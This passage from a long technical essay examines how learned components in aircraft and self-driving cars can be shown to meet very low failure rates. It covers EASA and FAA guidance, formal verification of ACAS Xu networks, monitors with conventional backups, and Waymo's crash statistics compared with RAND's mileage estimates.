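The rows are only a guide, because an assurance level is not a failure rate and a component's target depends on what else could prevent an accident if it fails, as with the runway detector. A component may also be allotted only part of the objective. If the network in a major failure condition is allotted a tenth of the 10⁻⁵, the 300,000 hours become three million.

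At the major level, the amount of data depends mostly on how the system uses the network. If a camera delivers ten images a second and any miss causes the failure, the limit is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per image, and a zero-failure test requires about 11 billion independent images. If the network produces one output per two-hour flight, the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per output, and the same test requires 150,000 cases.

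The Airbus calibration set of 181,000 cases would just be large enough for that if under-estimating the braking distance were a major failure condition and the whole objective were allotted to it. At 95% confidence, the set supports a miss rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. This assumes that the inputs are drawn as they occur in real landings and that the physics model is right. At least one kind of learned component can therefore meet the numerical objective for level C through held-out data alone, though this one is unusually favourable because it has a single output per flight and correct answers are easy to obtain.

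### MLEAP, the 2025 proposal and Issue 03

EASA expected a research project called MLEAP to supply several of the missing methods, including those for generalisation bounds and for converting those bounds into failure probabilities. The partners were Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The MLEAP Consortium's final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), came out two months after Issue 02.

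The consortium reviewed the known generalisation bounds and updated the first Daedalean report's classification of them. It warned about norm-based bounds, which measure a network's complexity by the size of its parameters. Some of these measures correlate negatively with generalisation, so a developer who chose the network with the best bound could end up with one that does worse on new data.

The MLEAP Consortium had mixed results in assessing whether a data set is complete and representative. It identified more than fifteen factors that affect the answer, drew on more than 80 references, and tried the most promising methods on tables and images. It found most of them worthwhile, but none could isolate even a subset of the factors, and all gave vague information that an expert had to interpret. A trial on speech data produced nothing useful. These methods would have to deal with epistemic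 uncertainty, so the process that EASA relies on for rare conditions still depends largely on judgement.

The consortium aimed for a word error rate of 10% in transcribing air traffic control instructions and 95% accuracy in finding damage on parked aircraft. Systems that meet these targets may be useful when a person checks their output, but the targets allow far too many errors for the difference between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ to matter.

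On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, the first stage in turning its guidance into rules. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gives the consultation period as three months. EASA says the notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the part of the European Union's AI Act that covers high-risk systems. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness but does not specify a failure rate. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as independent of technology, emphasizing transparency, human oversight and safety over the whole life of a system. Requirements that must fit every kind of AI can hardly prescribe a bound for neural networks, so the statistics will probably stay in supporting guidance.

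Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) presents it as the last concept paper under its current plan. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules and facts), and advanced automation in which a person may be remote or absent. The announcement doesn't mention a new way to bound rare failures or an end to the exclusion of levels A and B.

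*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post summarising the opening chapters, describes two ideas that are relevant to the exclusion. Systems could run in "shadow operations" to gather real-world data. An AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could also have its assurance level lowered by one, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions and never below a fixed floor. An EASA board would decide whether to allow the reduction.

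Shadow operation would help most where the required flight hours are already practical to collect. A hundred aircraft would gather enough hours for a major failure condition in about a year. The world's commercial jets fly about 80 million hours a year, so for a hazardous condition the network would have to run on all of them for four or five months, and someone would have to check whether its answers were right.

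The reduction for a net safety benefit is a bigger departure, since certification has traditionally given no credit for the accidents a system prevents. It also changes how much data an applicant needs. Suppose severe accidents happen once per million flight hours and a learned warning system would prevent half of them. The system prevents more severe accidents than it causes as long as its own failures cause fewer than one in two million hours. Six million hours without such a failure would show that at 95% confidence, which is one five-hundredth of the three billion hours needed for 10⁻⁹. The applicant would still need separate data to prove that the system prevents accidents.

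However, a lower assurance level changes how developers must work but doesn't change how much testing a given failure rate requires. If a hazardous function moved from level B to level C and its objective stayed at 10⁻⁷ per hour, Issue 02 would no longer exclude it, but a direct test would still take 30 million hours.

### Case by case in the United States

The FAA began to examine learned systems around 2021 or 2022, somewhat later than EASA. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the United States as working from applications up to standards, and Europe as doing the reverse. In its 2024 *Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance*, the FAA wants applicants to use existing certification methods unless these are clearly inadequate. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which continue to change in service, and intends to approve only learned systems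 initially. It also wants to start with advisory functions at level D and gain experience on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights.

Where existing rules don't fit a project, the FAA and the applicant use an issue paper to record what evidence will count for that project. Bezzecchi and colleagues give an example from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests fuel-efficient or otherwise favourable altitudes to the pilot. The function uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed too much computing. Collins submitted descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its training process, along with test results against the requirements. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can satisfy the rules.

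Collins picked the function because it was low-risk. It is level D, for which the FAA requires no calculated probability, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The agreement is a precedent for what documents a neural network developer should submit, but it leaves open how to demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour, let alone 10⁻⁹.

Both regulators hope that industry standards will supply more of the detail. A joint SAE and EUROCAE committee is writing one, which will be published as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EASA listed it as work in progress in March 2024. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who expected the first European approvals by the end of 2025, described the standards as still under development. Those approvals did not require the finished standard, because EASA can impose the objectives of its concept papers on a single project through special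 conditions. The joint standard covers the development process, like DO-178C for conventional software, so it is more likely to specify how developers document and check their work than how many test cases they need.

### Whether process is enough

EASA (2026) defends its approach as proportionate, arguing in a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors that the effort spent on assurance should match the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. It insists that AI must not lower safety expectations. Aviation has also accepted software based on its development process for decades, without assigning it a failure rate, and with a very good record. EASA adds in Issue 02 that uncertainty is not new, since engineers often lack precise failure rates for hardware too and compensate with conservative assumptions.

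This is persuasive for levels C and D. Applicants can obtain the data for some applications, and mistakes can be found in service and corrected before they do much damage. Under objectives SA-02 and SA-03, applicants must decide which data to record in service and set thresholds that show when the design assumptions no longer hold. Suppose a network is installed on a thousand aircraft that together fly three million hours a year. If it fails at 10⁻⁴ per hour when its objective was 10⁻⁵, there will be about 25 failures a month across the fleet instead of two or three. The operator would notice within weeks, and the failures would cause discomfort, extra work and possibly some injuries.

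At level A the same safeguard comes too late, because the first sign of trouble is likely to be a crash. If the true rate of a catastrophic failure is 10⁻⁷ per hour and the objective is 10⁻⁹, the fleet will have one such failure about every three years.

Critics can therefore object that EASA explains how to derive a failure probability from evidence only for the levels where that probability is moderately small. For rarer failures, the process objectives produce no number. The record of conventional software doesn't supply one either, since a network with a known error rate cannot be presumed free of faults.

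EASA has promised to revisit the exclusion when it has gained experience. Experience at levels C and D will show whether the objectives are workable and whether networks that satisfy them behave as predicted. But if ten approved networks each flew three million hours without a serious failure, the pooled 30 million hours would support an average failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour at best, and even that assumes the ten are comparable. As Littlewood and Strigini argued about conventional software, such a record is also weak evidence about an eleventh network unless the first ten were reliable because of the process.

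The route is missing, but the objection is a weaker criticism of Issue 02 than it first appears, since EASA excluded levels A and B partly because it lacked the methods. It would become a strong criticism if EASA lifted the exclusion because of a good record at lower levels. While the exclusion stands, an applicant who wants to use a network in a level A function has to design the system so that something other than the network meets the strict target.

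## A collision avoidance network: proof and a conventional backup

If a network has only a few input variables, a computer can sometimes check its output for every combination of their values, without estimating a failure rate from samples. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for ACAS Xu, a system that steers drones away from other aircraft. Where the check fails, a conventional system can take over.

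About once a second, ACAS Xu takes in the position, heading and speed of the other aircraft (the intruder), the drone's own speed, the time until the two lose vertical separation, and the last advice given. It then picks one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers computed the best choices in advance from a mathematical model of encounters and stored them in lookup tables. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) puts the tables at over 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the tables, which together take up less than 3 megabytes.

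Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had ended badly, the rule of three would only give an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁶ on the failure probability per encounter. Katz and colleagues also objected that a network accepts a continuous range of inputs, so a wrong advisory may lie between any two tested inputs.

### Checking every input at once

The ACAS Xu networks consist of simple units that pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero. Suppose a tiny network takes an input x between 0 and 1, has one such unit, h = max(0, 2x − 1), and outputs y = x − h. We want to prove that y never exceeds 0.5. There are two cases:

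- If x is at most 0.5, the unit outputs zero, so y = x, which is at most 0.5.
- If x is above 0.5, the unit outputs 2x − 1, so y = 1 − x, which is below 0.5.

These two short calculations cover infinitely many inputs. In each case the network is a straight-line function, so its largest value is easy to find even when there are many input variables.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 of these units, which gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off. The Reluplex solver avoids most of them by calculating limits on each unit's input. If the input is always positive in the region under study, the unit is always on, and the solver can ignore the off case. Katz and colleagues found that considering both cases for about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so the computing time can grow very rapidly with the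 size of the network.

A successful proof shows that no input in the region violates the property, so the probability of a violation there is zero however often each input occurs. The earlier argument that a distribution-free guarantee needs about 1/δ cases depends on developers learning about errors only by sampling them. A verifier works from the network's weights instead, so it can detect errors however rare they are. But someone has to specify mathematically which answers are wrong.

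### What the proofs established

Katz and colleagues wrote ten such conditions. For 42 networks, they proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations where an intruder is directly ahead. Another condition limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Proving this for 41 networks took about four and a half days of computing, and the solver ran out of time on four more.

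They also found counterexamples. One condition required that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring choice when the intruder is far away, and 35 networks violated it. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. Another counterexample was a real error. With a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", the network should have advised either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict". The solver found an input for which the network advised neither and disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

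Those early networks have since become a standard test for verification software. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools each settled all 186 questions about them, proving 139 properties and refuting 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The refutations concern old research networks, so they are not evidence of faults in any system now flying.

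Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. In the competition's main track, the winning tool settled 3,164 questions and gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 such answers. For networks, the competition now provides something close to the record of false proofs that Littlewood and Strigini found missing for software. Some of its questions are designed to fool the tools, so one error in about 3,000 isn't an estimate of how often an ordinary proof is wrong, but nobody could justify a figure as low as 10⁻⁹ for the chance of a faulty proof.

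One remedy is for the verifier to output its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tests ways to shorten such proofs, using examples that include the ACAS Xu networks. Rounding also creates doubt, because many tools assume exact arithmetic while the aircraft's computer rounds numbers. Ladner and colleagues warn that the verdict on an input very close to the limit can depend on how the software does its arithmetic, so an applicant would need to prove the property with some margin.

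When a property fails, a verifier can also help measure how often it fails. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower limits on the probability that an ACAS Xu network violates a property. This amounts to Pai's sum over wrong inputs, with whole regions in place of individual cases. The calculation requires an assumed distribution of inputs. In the published comparison, every method also filtered out regions smaller than 10⁻⁵, which looks far too coarse for a target of 10⁻⁹.

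### The network where it agrees, the table elsewhere

Ten properties cover only some of what a collision avoidance system must get right. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) chose a more complete requirement, that the system always give advice consistent with the table. They didn't need a perfect network, because they kept the parts of the table where the network's advice might differ.

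They divided the inputs into boxes whose corners are neighbouring entries in the table. A box passes if every advisory the network can give inside it is one that the table gives at a corner. A fast, approximate tool cleared the easy boxes in about 15 minutes, and exact solvers, including Reluplex, worked on the rest for 48 to 63 hours. They put the table entries for any failed box into a "safety net". In flight, a small conventional program looks up which box the current input falls in. If that box failed, the system uses the stored table entries, and otherwise it uses the network.

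The proof covered 304,000 boxes, with both aircraft at fixed speeds and no time left before they lost vertical separation. Damour and colleagues argue that the chosen speeds are usually the worst case, which is a weaker claim than the rest of the proof. Covering all the speeds in the table would take about 37 million boxes, 121 times as many. At the same pace, that would take one machine eight to ten months, or a modest cluster a few days.

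Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built the same kind of hybrid for simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems (*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, 2026). They ran the networks on every table entry, rather than proving anything about boxes, and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
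|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Combined size of networks and stored entries | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The hybrid makes no errors on the table entries, and Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies EASA's objective for a generalisation bound, with a gap of exactly zero. A hybrid with a poor network would also make no errors, but it would need more memory for the stored answers. The full ACAS Xu specification is much larger, with around 1.2 billion states per network. At the 20 microseconds per answer they measured for the small horizontal system, running through one network's states would take under seven hours.

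The guarantee applies only at the table entries. In flight, the system rounds each input to the nearest entry, while the original tables interpolate between entries. The horizontal table has 41 bearings for the full circle, so if they are evenly spaced, rounding can shift the intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees, or about 1,600 feet sideways at a range of 20,000 feet. The check therefore shows that the system agrees perfectly with a coarser policy than the one the designers computed. Damour's boxes avoid this weakness because they include the space between the entries.

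### What agreement with the table leaves open

Even if the network matched the table perfectly, it would be only as good as the table, and the justification for the table depends on a model of encounters. The proofs described so far also cover only one decision at a time, so they don't show that a drone following the advice will avoid the intruder.

Christensen and colleagues credit a 2019 study by Julian and Kochenderfer with proving that the simplified systems avoid collisions over a whole sequence of advisories. Any such proof must assume limits on how the aircraft move. If a damaged drone turns more slowly than the model allows, or an intruder turns towards it more sharply, the proof no longer applies. The simplified horizontal system also fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, but real intruders will fly at other speeds.

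Sensor error is easier to include if it has a limit, because the verifier can check every input within that limit of the measured one. Katz and colleagues did this around five arbitrary inputs. For one, they proved that changing each of its numbers by up to 0.025, in the network's own units, could never change the advisory, but they found a change of at most 0.05 that did. An applicant who knows the largest possible sensor error can therefore test whether it could change the advisory. Engineers may be able to supply that limit for a transponder or a speed sensor, but it has to come from data for a network that estimates positions from camera images.

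### When a camera feeds the controller

Nobody can extend the exhaustive check to the camera by treating the pixels as inputs. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, and there is no formula for which combinations show an aircraft two kilometres away. One workaround is to train a second network that generates images from the aircraft's position and a few numbers for other variation, and then verify the two networks together. Ladner and colleagues describe a test set of this kind for an aircraft that taxis by camera, and nine tools settled all 60 of its questions. But those proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so they don't apply to images taken through a dirty lens if the generator never produces any.

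The alternative is to split the argument. Developers calibrate a bound on the camera network's error, and then prove that the controller is safe as long as the error stays within it. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, survey many ways to use calibrated bounds in verification and control. A failure can happen either when the bound is broken or when it holds, so

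P(failure) = P(failure and bound broken) + P(failure and bound holds).

The first term is at most the miss rate δ, because a failure with the bound broken can't be more common than a broken bound. The second is at most the probability of failure given that the bound holds. Therefore

P(failure) ≤ δ + P(failure given that the bound holds).

A perfect proof makes the last term zero and leaves P(failure) ≤ δ. Suppose the 3,488 runway images from the first example were independent and gave a 40-metre bound on the distance error, with a miss rate of 1 in 3,489. Even with a proof that the aircraft always lands safely when the error is within 40 metres, the combined bound on the failure probability would still be no lower than about 2.9 × 10⁻⁴.

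That figure is per image. Over an approach with 1,800 images, the chance that at least one has an error above the bound is at most 1,800 × δ, or about 52%, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. If developers instead score each approach by its worst error, δ applies to the whole approach. With one approach in a two-hour flight, δ could then be 2 × 10⁻⁹, and calibration would require at least 500 million approaches.

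Few misses would cause a crash, so the true failure rate may be far below δ. Developers can bring δ closer to that rate by proving the controller safe for larger errors, say up to 60 metres, because larger errors are rarer. This helps only until the bound reaches the largest error in the calibration set, where δ stops falling at about 1/n.

### The arithmetic of a monitor and a backup

Damour's design switches to the table for inputs that a computer has identified in advance. Nobody can list the bad inputs for a camera, so a monitor has to judge during the flight whether to hand control to a conventional backup. This arrangement is called run-time assurance. The system fails if the monitor misses a dangerous network error, or if it switches and the backup fails:

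system failure rate = e × m + s × b.

Here e is the hourly rate of dangerous network errors, m is the fraction of them that the monitor misses, s is the hourly rate of switches to the backup (including those caused by false alarms), and b is the probability that the backup fails after a switch. The probability b has to be measured in the conditions that cause switches, since fog that causes network errors may also make the backup fail.

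Suppose the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor catches 999 out of 1,000. It switches once in 100 hours, mostly because of false alarms, and the backup fails once in 100,000 switches. Then

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ + 10⁻² × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁷ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

With the monitor and backup, the system's failure probability is about 900 times lower than the network's alone. That is low enough for a major failure condition but still 1,100 times too high for a catastrophic one. If the network and switching rate stay the same and each term gets half of the allowance, reaching 10⁻⁹ requires m to be at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ and b at most 5 × 10⁻⁸.

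Damour's hybrid does much better on this formula. Within the region the proof covers, the check catches every disagreement with the table, so m is zero, and the backup is the table itself. The remaining risks are faults in the hardware or the conventional code, and errors in the proof.

### Whether the monitor only moves the problem

If a monitor relies on test data, its miss rate m must also be established by testing. Showing with 95% confidence that m is at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ takes about six million dangerous network errors, all of which the monitor must catch. If the network makes one such error per 1,000 hours, collecting them takes six billion hours of operation, while testing the whole system directly would take three billion.

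Adding a monitor doesn't shorten the test, whatever numbers are chosen. Testing the monitor takes 3/m errors, which arrive at a rate of e per hour, so the test lasts 3/(e × m) hours. The product e × m is the failure rate that the developers want to demonstrate, and a direct test of that rate would take just as long. The test is twice as long in the example only because half of the allowance went to the backup. Developers could create errors faster in simulation, but then the result would depend on how closely those errors resemble real ones.

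A calibrated monitor has the same limit. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) predict the rest of a flight or drive and its safety margin. They use recorded trajectories to calibrate a bound on how far these predictions overstate the margin, and the monitor accepts the situation only if the predicted margin is larger than the bound. The monitor can therefore accept an unsafe run only if the bound fails, which has probability at most δ. Each trajectory provides one score, so δ applies per trajectory, for a prediction made at one chosen time. The guarantee covers the product of e and m directly, but a δ of 10⁻⁹ requires a billion trajectories.

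The solution is a monitor whose reliability doesn't depend on recognising network errors. For example, suppose a network taxis an aircraft at 10 metres a second towards a line it must not cross. The brakes can slow the aircraft by at least 2 metres a second every second, so stopping takes at most 10² ÷ (2 × 2) = 25 metres. Half a second of delay adds 5 metres, and an allowance for position error adds 3. A conventional program can therefore apply the brakes whenever the aircraft is within 33 metres of the line and still moving at 10 metres a second. At 5 metres a second the threshold falls to about 12 metres, so an aircraft that slows down as normal never triggers the rule.

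This rule works the same way whether the network misread a sign, failed in low sun or met a situation nobody had imagined. It misses only if the position sensors are wrong by more than the allowance or the conventional equipment breaks. Suppose two sensors each overstate the distance by more than 3 metres in one case in 2,000, and the program brakes if either one puts the line within 33 metres. If their errors are independent, both are wrong by that much in one case in four million, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the limit for m. About 6,000 cases per sensor would be enough to demonstrate the individual error rates. Engineers would still have to justify the assumption of independence separately, but they have long experience of doing so for sensors.

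Such a rule works only if conventional sensors can measure the danger. A map can give the position of a line, but a temporary No Entry sign has to be read. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel treat the braking version of the runway sign classifier as a safety monitor. This monitor is itself a network, so it needs its own assurance case. They require it to detect more than 95% of signs in test images. If it missed 5% of the signs that the crew overlooked, it would reduce those errors twentyfold at best.

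Simple rules also tend to be cautious. Christensen and colleagues note that TCAS II, the conventional collision avoidance system that ACAS X is meant to replace, often raises false alarms and adds to pilots' work. A cautious backup rule would likewise switch when it didn't need to, and every unnecessary switch increases s and takes control from the network the developers wanted to use. If the rule triggered once an hour instead of once in 100 hours, the backup in the example would have to be 100 times more reliable, failing at most once in two billion switches.

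## What self-driving fleets can show by driving

Sampling alone has come closest to its target with self-driving cars. A company can run many similar cars at once, and the usual standard is the human driver, whose fatal crashes are far more common than the failures aviation tolerates in aircraft systems. By the end of June 2026, the American robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is enough to show that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, but not yet that they have fewer deaths.

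### The RAND calculation

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far a driverless fleet would have to go to prove itself. Their report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, starts from the 32,719 people who died on US roads in 2013. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles that year, so the rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, with a mile as the trial, a claim of parity at 95% confidence requires

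3.0 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. Suppose the fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human rate. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would average about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43. But the fleet's count would typically vary by about 6.6 either way, and a 95% test requires a gap of 1.645 times that, or almost 11. The expected gap is only just that large, so the fleet would fail the test half the time. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet must drive more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of passing.

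The gap grows in proportion to the miles driven, but the random variation grows only with their square root, so a small improvement takes many miles to detect. If the fleet is only 5% better than human drivers, the required distance rises from 11 billion miles to 215 billion.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before release. Their hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would cover about 22 million miles a year. In March 2026 Waymo reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 208 million a year. Even at that pace, 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years. The benchmark, the US death rate, would probably change in that time, since it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

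A large improvement is much easier to demonstrate. A test that allows two deaths needs about 6.3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 578 million miles. If the fleet's death rate is 80% below the human rate, it has about an 87% chance of passing. At Waymo's pace, that test would take less than three years.

### What Waymo's miles show

Waymo takes its crashes from the reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator, and it counts them regardless of who was at fault. The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark by where in each city its cars drive. The benchmark varies greatly by location, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers,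 uses these methods on the first 56.7 million miles.

The table covers all 271.3 million miles. The approximate counts come from the rates and reductions that Waymo publishes, and the intervals are calculated from those counts with the exact Poisson method. The intervals leave out uncertainty in the human benchmark, which makes little difference because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities. The last column assumes an average speed of 25 miles per hour.

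| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo crashes | Reduction, with 95% interval | Waymo crashes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79% to 85%) | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77% to 85%) | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85% to 99%) | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |

These differences are far too large to be luck, so any serious doubt must concern the comparison itself. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Robotaxis also sometimes travel empty, which could lower their injury count, but their airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for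 the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, very close to Waymo's own figure. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, Smart Cities Dive reports rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

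Many of the remaining crashes might happen even if the robotaxi drove better. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS paper, finds that Waymo's cars rear-end other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers do, but are rear-ended only 40% less often.

### Why deaths are still open

Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. The three or so crashes in the most severe category would include any fatal ones, unless Waymo is still waiting for a police report. At RAND's national rate, there would be about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. If none of Waymo's crashes was fatal, the fleet was just short of the 275 million miles needed to show parity with human drivers, and it would have reached that total within a week. If one was fatal, the 95% upper limit would be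 about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, 60% above the human rate.

The national rate is only a rough benchmark for city taxis. It includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles, and it counts deaths per mile for traffic as a whole. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles of traffic, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A fleet's crash rate is of the second kind, because it counts every crash that one of the fleet's cars is in. A fleet that drives as well as people will therefore appear worse than RAND's benchmark. Waymo has published a benchmark for fatal crashes that avoids this mismatch, and plans to use it once its fleet has driven enough miles.

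Inferring deaths from injuries requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution, so the argument would no longer be distribution-free. The assumption is that Waymo's serious crashes are fatal as often as those of human drivers, in which case the 95% reduction would apply to deaths too. This is plausible, since the cars don't speed or drink, and in simulated versions of real fatal crashes they avoided most collisions. But as Waymo points out, a technology could in principle cause few serious injuries and still cause deaths.

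### Beside aviation's one in a billion

At 25 miles per hour, the speed RAND assumed, the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 270 times aviation's 10⁻⁹. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would take about 10.9 million hours at that speed. A slower average speed would mean more hours and lower hourly rates. At 15 miles per hour, the rates in the table would be 40% lower.

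To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet would have to drive 3 billion hours without a death. At an average of 25 mph, that is 75 billion miles, or about 360 years of driving at Waymo's annual mileage.

But aviation applies 10⁻⁹ to each catastrophic failure condition separately, while a car's death rate covers all causes together. The closer comparison is the figure from which aviation derived that limit, the 10⁻⁷ per hour that the British authority set for all of an aircraft's systems combined. A fleet could support that figure by driving 750 million miles without a death, which would take Waymo less than four years. This test is stricter than aviation's because it would count deaths that another driver caused. So a robotaxi fleet could plausibly match aviation's combined figure, though an airliner crash can kill hundreds of people and a car crash rarely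 kills more than a few.

### What weakens the count

All these calculations treat the miles as repeated trials of one system in unchanging conditions. Waymo's miles come from many versions of its software, which it combines to measure the effect of the service as a whole. This is reasonable for that purpose, and other vehicle safety research does the same. But the combined record is weaker evidence about the newest version, for which Waymo relies on a separate review before each release.

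If a cautious regulator counted only the miles driven since the last software update, a month of driving would provide about 17 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 65 injury crashes and Waymo, at its usual rate, about 12. Twelve crashes give an upper limit of about 19 at 95% confidence, so one month would be enough to show a 70% reduction. A month gives almost no evidence about deaths, because even human drivers would average only 0.2. Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged for 16 months without a death to reach 275 million miles.

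The same problem arises when a fleet moves to a new city. By June 2026, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Austin or Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about 3.6 over the same distance in Austin, so Waymo's lower count there is statistically significant at the 95% level. In Atlanta they would have had only 1.9, and a fleet with the human crash rate would have about a 15% chance of recording none.

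An average can also hide a rare danger. Waymo's current cities get hardly any snow. Suppose that on icy roads its cars were a hundred times as deadly as the average human driver, and that ice covered one in 10,000 of the miles they drive now. Over 271.3 million miles, we would expect 0.03 deaths on ice, so nobody would notice the danger. In a city where one mile in 20 is icy, the same cars would kill people at about five times the average human rate.

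Miles aren't independent either, because every car runs the same software and one bad release can make the whole fleet fail in the same week. If none of a company's 50 releases has been dangerous, the rule of three still allows up to a 6% chance that the next one will be, however many miles the fleet has driven. A large fleet helps reveal common problems quickly. If a release made injury crashes ten times as frequent, Waymo would see about 27 in a week instead of three. But a release that caused only rare fatal errors could remain in use for months before anyone noticed.

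Some analysts have tried to assess safety sooner by counting disengagements, when a safety driver takes over from the software during testing. These are far more common than crashes, and their rate has fallen over the years. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, advise against using that trend as evidence of safety. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes miss real danger, and they may pay less attention as the software improves. A falling trend also can't show that the latest update was an improvement, since a bad update looks normal until the first failure.

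### Adding what engineers already believe

The RAND calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. Zhao and colleagues aim to include that knowledge without overstating it, using a method called conservative Bayesian inference.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible death rate, and nobody can justify so much detail. Zhao and colleagues ask for only one main belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers. They also set a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, because a tyre or an engine can fail even if the software is perfect. Many sets of probabilities fit these beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

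When the test has produced no deaths, the worst case is easy to describe. The 90% all sits exactly at the goal, because a better car would be even more likely to have a clean record. The other 10% sits just above the human rate, because a car that is barely too dangerous is the hardest to catch. Let θ be the prior confidence, g the goal and p the human rate. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is

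θ(1−g)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1−g)ⁿ + (1−θ)(1−p)ⁿ].

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n ≈ ln[19 × (1−θ)/θ] ÷ (p − g).

With θ at 0.9, the logarithm is 0.747. The human rate is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and the goal is a hundredth of that, so n is about 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. With θ at 0.1, n is 476 million miles. The formula matches RAND's figure when θ is about 0.49, although the two 95% levels mean different things. RAND's describes how often an unsafe fleet would fail the test, while this one is a degree of belief.

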